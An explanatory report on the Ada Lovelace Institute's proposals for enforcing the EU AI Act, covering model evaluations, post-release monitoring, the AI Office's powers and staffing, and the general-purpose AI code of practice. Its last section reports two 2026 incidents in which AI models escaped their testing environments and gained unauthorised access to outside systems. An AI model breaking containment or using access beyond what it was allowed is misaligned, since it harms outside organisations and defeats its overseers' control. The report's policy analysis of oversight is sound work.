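The institute's later research makes its proposal harder to defend. Its 2024 report *Under the radar?* found that evaluations of foundation models are useful but cannot show on their own that a model is safe, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. Much of the evidence at an approval gate would come from these evaluations, so a model could pass and still be unsafe. The proposal did include other protections, such as staged release. The finding is also a problem for Article 55, which relies heavily on evaluations and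 leaves the company to arrange them.

### Watching models after release

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argued that some problems appear only in use, for example when someone connects a model to a web browser or two AI systems interact. If tests before sale cannot find every danger, regulators need to know what happens afterwards. The paper set out three kinds of information to collect: which companies and sectors use a model, what people do with it, and what harm results.

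Different organisations hold information about how a foundation model is used. A cloud company may know which businesses use the model, while the maker of an application knows more about how people use it. The people affected may be the first to notice harm. The team wanted governments to require reporting and to give independent researchers access. They compared this with the way card companies give anonymised payment data to the UK's Office for National Statistics.

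Privacy is the main difficulty. Stein and Dunlop warned that political freedom would suffer if governments scanned people's conversations with chatbots. They mentioned narrower options, such as collecting voluntary samples or monitoring only high-risk industries and businesses that use autonomous AI agents. A further paper, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), proposed linking information on use with records of incidents and their effects.

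Monitoring would have helped only partly with the open model in the example, because its developer cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers. Regulators would depend on reports from companies, users and people affected. The FDA's experience is also discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A regulator has more influence over a company that still needs its permission to sell.

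Political support for approval has since weakened. In August 2024, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* called any enforcement before sale "a distant prospect" in the United States. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute has also studied how market incentives could make AI auditing more professional where governments do not require it.

The EU's duties for new GPAI models have applied since August 2025, but they still do not require independent approval before sale. The institute continues to call for outside scrutiny. In a 2026 report on public-sector AI, it recommended independent audits and continuous monitoring in place of one-off checks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). Such audits could help a public body decide whether to use a system,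 but they would not give a regulator the power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

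## What did the team want from the AI Office and the code of practice?

The Commission's 2021 proposal left most enforcement to national authorities. An AI Board, made up mainly of their representatives, would have advised the Commission and helped the authorities work together, but could not have investigated companies. In its October 2023 briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute backed the Parliament's plan for a central AI Office with much stronger powers.

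### The case for a central regulator

National authorities were not equally prepared to enforce the Act. The briefing quoted a Brookings analysis which found that only Spain, among the five most populous EU countries, seemed ready. National authorities also enforce the GDPR, and the institute thought this had sometimes given people different levels of protection in different countries. If a company sells CV-ranking software across the EU, a rejected applicant's chances should not depend on which country's authority checks it.

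The institute also argued that developers know far more about their models than officials do. A central office could demand information directly from companies, build expertise and share what it learned with national authorities. That is more realistic than expecting each of 27 countries to hire people who can test the most advanced models.

Most of the powers the institute supported were already in the Parliament's text. The Office would coordinate investigations involving several countries, inspect companies on site or remotely, sometimes without warning, and issue binding guidance. The institute wanted to add a published record of serious incidents and near misses, which would include reports from whistleblowers and affected people. It also wanted an EU Benchmarking Institute to develop ways to measure whether models were safe. The briefing cited a survey in which 96% of 51 experts supported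 feedback and incident-reporting mechanisms of this kind. The respondents all worked on the governance of advanced AI, so they may have been more favourable than most.

The institute says it helped the EU institutions conceive the stronger Office, but there is no independent confirmation of its role. The Nuffield Foundation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the AI Office among the institute's recommendations that the Act included. But the foundation funds the institute, and a law can include a recommendation without having been influenced by it. The same sentence of the report is also not very careful, since it confuses GPAI models with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. The institute's 2023 briefing credited the Parliament with the proposal and cited work on the same subject by The Future Society, a think tank.

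### Money and staff

The institute wanted the AI Office to have at least as much money as regulators in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where safety and public trust matter most. Its briefing cited Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff, and Office for Nuclear Regulation, which had about £90 million and 700 staff. The institute expected an EU regulator for AI to need well over these amounts because the EU market is so much larger.

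Some of the money would come from a compulsory fee on developers whose training spending or computing use passed a threshold. The precedent was the European Medicines Agency, which gets about 80% of its funding from the companies it regulates. A fee would make the largest developers pay for the regulatory work they create, but it could also leave the regulator dependent on a few companies.

The Act as adopted in 2024 contains no such fee. The Parliament had wanted an independent body, but the Office is part of the Commission and competes with other departments for money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, against £100 million in initial funding for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Neither figure is an annual budget, so they cannot be compared directly with the aviation and nuclear figures.

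The Office has grown slowly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff around the end of 2024, only about 30 of them working on the Act, and called for more than 200. By autumn 2025 the Office had over 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It seems to have missed that target. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that in 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the total as "more than 140", including over 40 in the AI safety unit.

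Transformer gave several reasons for the hiring difficulty. Recent vacancies offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, far below what AI companies offer. Recruitment took months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was pressure to balance nationalities. At least two people had left for the British institute, which had about 250 staff and can hire from almost any country. Money from the fee would have helped with pay only if the EU had also relaxed its salary scales.

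The comparison with aviation is also less persuasive than it looks, because an aviation authority oversees airlines, airports, aircraft and pilots, while the Act's strictest model rules apply to perhaps a dozen companies. The British AI institute is a closer match, and it still supports the team's argument, because it had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 even though it had no AI law to enforce.

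### What can the Office do now?

The Office gained its powers to enforce the GPAI rules on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. Companies must now answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| What the institute asked for in 2023 | The position in late 2026 |
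|---|---|
| A central regulator | The Office supervises GPAI models and some AI systems, but national authorities still supervise most high-risk systems |
| Inspections, some of them unannounced | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, but the Act's articles on GPAI do not provide for surprise visits |
| Joint investigations | The Office supports them where a high-risk system poses a serious risk in at least two countries |
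| A published record of incidents and near misses | Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the Office, which need not publish them, and near misses do not count |
| Reports from whistleblowers and affected persons | The Office has an online tool for each |
| Binding guidance | The Commission's guidelines are not binding |
| A fee on large developers | The 2024 Act has none |

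According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the whistleblower tool covers both models and systems, while the public complaint tool covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider through a separate channel.

The AI omnibus widened the Office's remit. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model. This would normally cover a chatbot from a large AI company. The Commission's proposal had also included systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, according to IPEX, a database of EU legislative documents. The wider remit brings the Office closer to the central regulator that the institute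 wanted. But national authorities still supervise a small company's CV-ranking tool if it is built on another developer's model, so their uneven capacity remains a problem for the kind of system the rejected job applicant is most likely to encounter.

A draft regulation of March 2026 would set rules for how the Commission evaluates models. Uuk (2026) writes in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that it would give evaluators access to a model's weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission could also make a company switch off logging, so that the company could not watch the tests and adjust the model's behaviour. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, welcomed these powers but objected that the draft did not require the Commission to publish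 its findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed incident record would have filled part of that gap.

The Office got its outside advisers only two months before enforcement began, when the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of the Advisory Forum and a 60-member Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026. Dunlop had hoped the forum would gather the views of affected people on questions such as the release of large models, and had warned against treating this as a "tick-box" exercise. The Scientific Panel advises on GPAI models and can alert the Office to systemic risks. Its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who wrote the 2023 post on the AI value chain with Dunlop and Küspert.

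### Who wrote the code of practice?

The Act describes the duties of GPAI providers in general terms. For example, it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify which risks to test for or how. The code of practice fills in these details until the EU has official standards.

Neither the Parliament nor the Council had proposed such a code before the trilogues. The idea apparently came from a paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023, in which they opposed strict rules for foundation models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct.

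In the early 2024 interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Dunlop expected "an industry-led voluntary code" and said that history suggested such codes rarely hold companies to account. Dunlop thought companies would put commercial interests before safety when the two conflicted, unless strong regulation stopped them. Dunlop wanted all relevant groups to take part and the EU to make the results binding through secondary legislation.

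The drafting turned out to be less industry-led than that. In July 2024 the AI Office invited companies, researchers and civil society groups to take part, and received 427 responses to a consultation. It appointed 13 independent experts, most of them specialists in computer science or AI governance, to lead four working groups and write the text. The experts were unpaid and did not need the companies' agreement on the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

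Model providers still had better access than other participants. They met the experts in dedicated workshops, while about 1,000 stakeholders shared a few plenary sessions in which only a small number could speak. Everyone could send written comments, and the experts could agree to separate meetings. Providers had this extra access for a practical reason, since they had to decide whether to sign the code, but it also gave them more opportunities to argue for weaker rules.

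According to the Nuffield Foundation, the institute joined the working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment and mitigation, and corporate governance. Its participation does not show that it changed the text. Any one participant's influence is hard to trace because the experts who led the groups signed confidentiality declarations that last until July 2030.

Signing the code is voluntary, as Dunlop predicted. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, and can show in other ways how they do so. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while other companies can expect more requests for information. A company's commitments under the code may also reduce a fine. But signing does not prove compliance, and the Commission can still find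 that a signatory has broken the law.

The Act also allows something close to what Dunlop wanted. The Commission can use an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, to give a code "general validity" across the EU. Lawyers disagree about what this would mean, but it might make the code the only accepted way to show compliance. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board instead took the lighter step of declaring the code adequate.

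### The third draft and the final code

In a March 2025 statement on the third draft of the code, Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, compared a GPAI model to a car engine. Regulators set safety standards for the engine so that they don't have to repeat the same checks for every car that uses it. The code would do something similar for the thousands of applications built on a few models.

Marcus found the safeguards "considerably diluted" since the first draft. The drafters had narrowed the range of risks and seemed to have cut back whistleblower protections. But the third draft made it harder for providers to avoid independent external assessment and introduced a way to share information with the Office before release. Marcus thought the draft was a useful compliance tool that largely consolidated what companies already did, and hoped regular updates would strengthen it.

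Most of these judgements also apply to the final code:

- **Risks.** The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final code requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, but they have much more discretion over these.
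- **Whistleblowers.** The final code mentions telling staff about whistleblower policies and not retaliating against people who report risks, but only as examples of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law now offers firmer protection, because it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.
- **External assessment.** Independent evaluators must test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the provider cannot find anyone qualified. A public call open for 20 working days is an example of a sufficient search.
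- **Information before release.** Providers must prepare a report on the model's risks and safeguards and normally give it to the Office by the time they release the model. They do not have to wait for approval.

External assessment was the most disputed of these. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that relying on internal tests would let companies grade their own work, and noted that EU law requires outside checks even for syringes and boilers. They wanted an exemption only where a four-week search had found no qualified assessor. The final wording is close to this but adds an exemption for similar models. The institute got part of the third-party testing it had asked for in 2023, but without a regulator's decision at the end.

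The final code goes further on risk analysis than Marcus's description of the draft might suggest. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the code's rules on risk modelling and estimation a major advance on current practice. A company must work out how its model could lead to serious harm, then estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. But the law firm Paul, Weiss found less detail than before on what companies must put in their risk frameworks, and warned in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the greater reliance on general principles left the requirements unclear.

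Marcus also stressed how few companies the strictest rules would affect. Research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, suggested that the rules on systemic risk then covered about 25 models, and the drafters expected them to affect 5 to 15 companies at any one time. The number of models has probably risen since, because the Act's computing threshold is fixed and training runs keep growing.

Twenty-six companies signed the code at first, and 27 had signed by mid-September 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The total is higher than the drafters' estimate because providers of less powerful models can sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, one of the largest developers, refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance by other means.

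### Did the code ask too much or too little?

Some companies thought the drafts went into too much detail. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, called many of the proposed commitments on systemic risk "overly prescriptive" or duplicative. It objected, for example, to a rule that companies devote a fixed share of engineering hours to assessing risks, because better tools might soon make those hours unnecessary. This objection is sensible, because a company should not have to spend more time on a test than the test needs, and an hours target doesn't measure the quality of the work.

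The broader complaint about cost is weaker. Marcus argued that testing and monitoring would take only a small fraction of the computing needed to train a model above the threshold. Marcus gave no figures, but a company that can afford such a training run can probably afford an outside evaluation. The drafters also made concessions, cutting the safety and security commitments from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final code.

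Civil society groups objected that the code neglected fundamental rights. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights group CDT criticised the drafters for moving discrimination and privacy to a list of optional risks. Providers would have to assess these only if they arose specifically from the advanced capabilities that distinguish the largest models. CDT thought this ignored how widely people use such models. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

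The drafters had justified the change in the third draft by saying that other laws, including the Act's rules on high-risk systems, dealt better with these risks. This is only partly convincing in the job applicant's case. The maker of a CV-ranking tool will have to check its data for bias, but it may be unable to find or fix bias in a model that another company trained. The omnibus has also postponed the duty to check until December 2027. Until then, neither the code nor the high-risk rules reliably require anyone to look for such bias.

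The final code partly answered CDT by including fundamental rights among the types of risk that providers must consider. But discrimination is still not one of the four risks that they must always assess. Outside evaluators are unlikely to correct this, because they evaluate the risks that the provider has chosen. The code also requires providers to publish summaries of their safety reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may not learn what a provider left out.

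The institute took a position between the two sides. Marcus shared the concern about the narrower range of risks but urged EU institutions to adopt the code and make later versions more ambitious. The institute preferred a weak code to none, as it had with the Act.

### The first enforcement cases

For the first year after the GPAI rules took effect, the AI Office could not use its full investigative powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel during this period. But it announced the panel's members only ten months into that year, so the arrangement cannot have helped much.

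The AI Office's first serious test followed two incidents that companies disclosed in summer 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

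Virkkunen said the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The last two had been priorities for the institute since 2023. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The institute does not appear to have commented publicly on the cases.

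The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts both incidents beyond the Office's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. The institute's 2023 proposals would have involved regulators earlier, by making developers report large training runs when they began. They would have given officials a clearer right to ask about models still in the laboratory, but they did not include rules for containing a model during tests.
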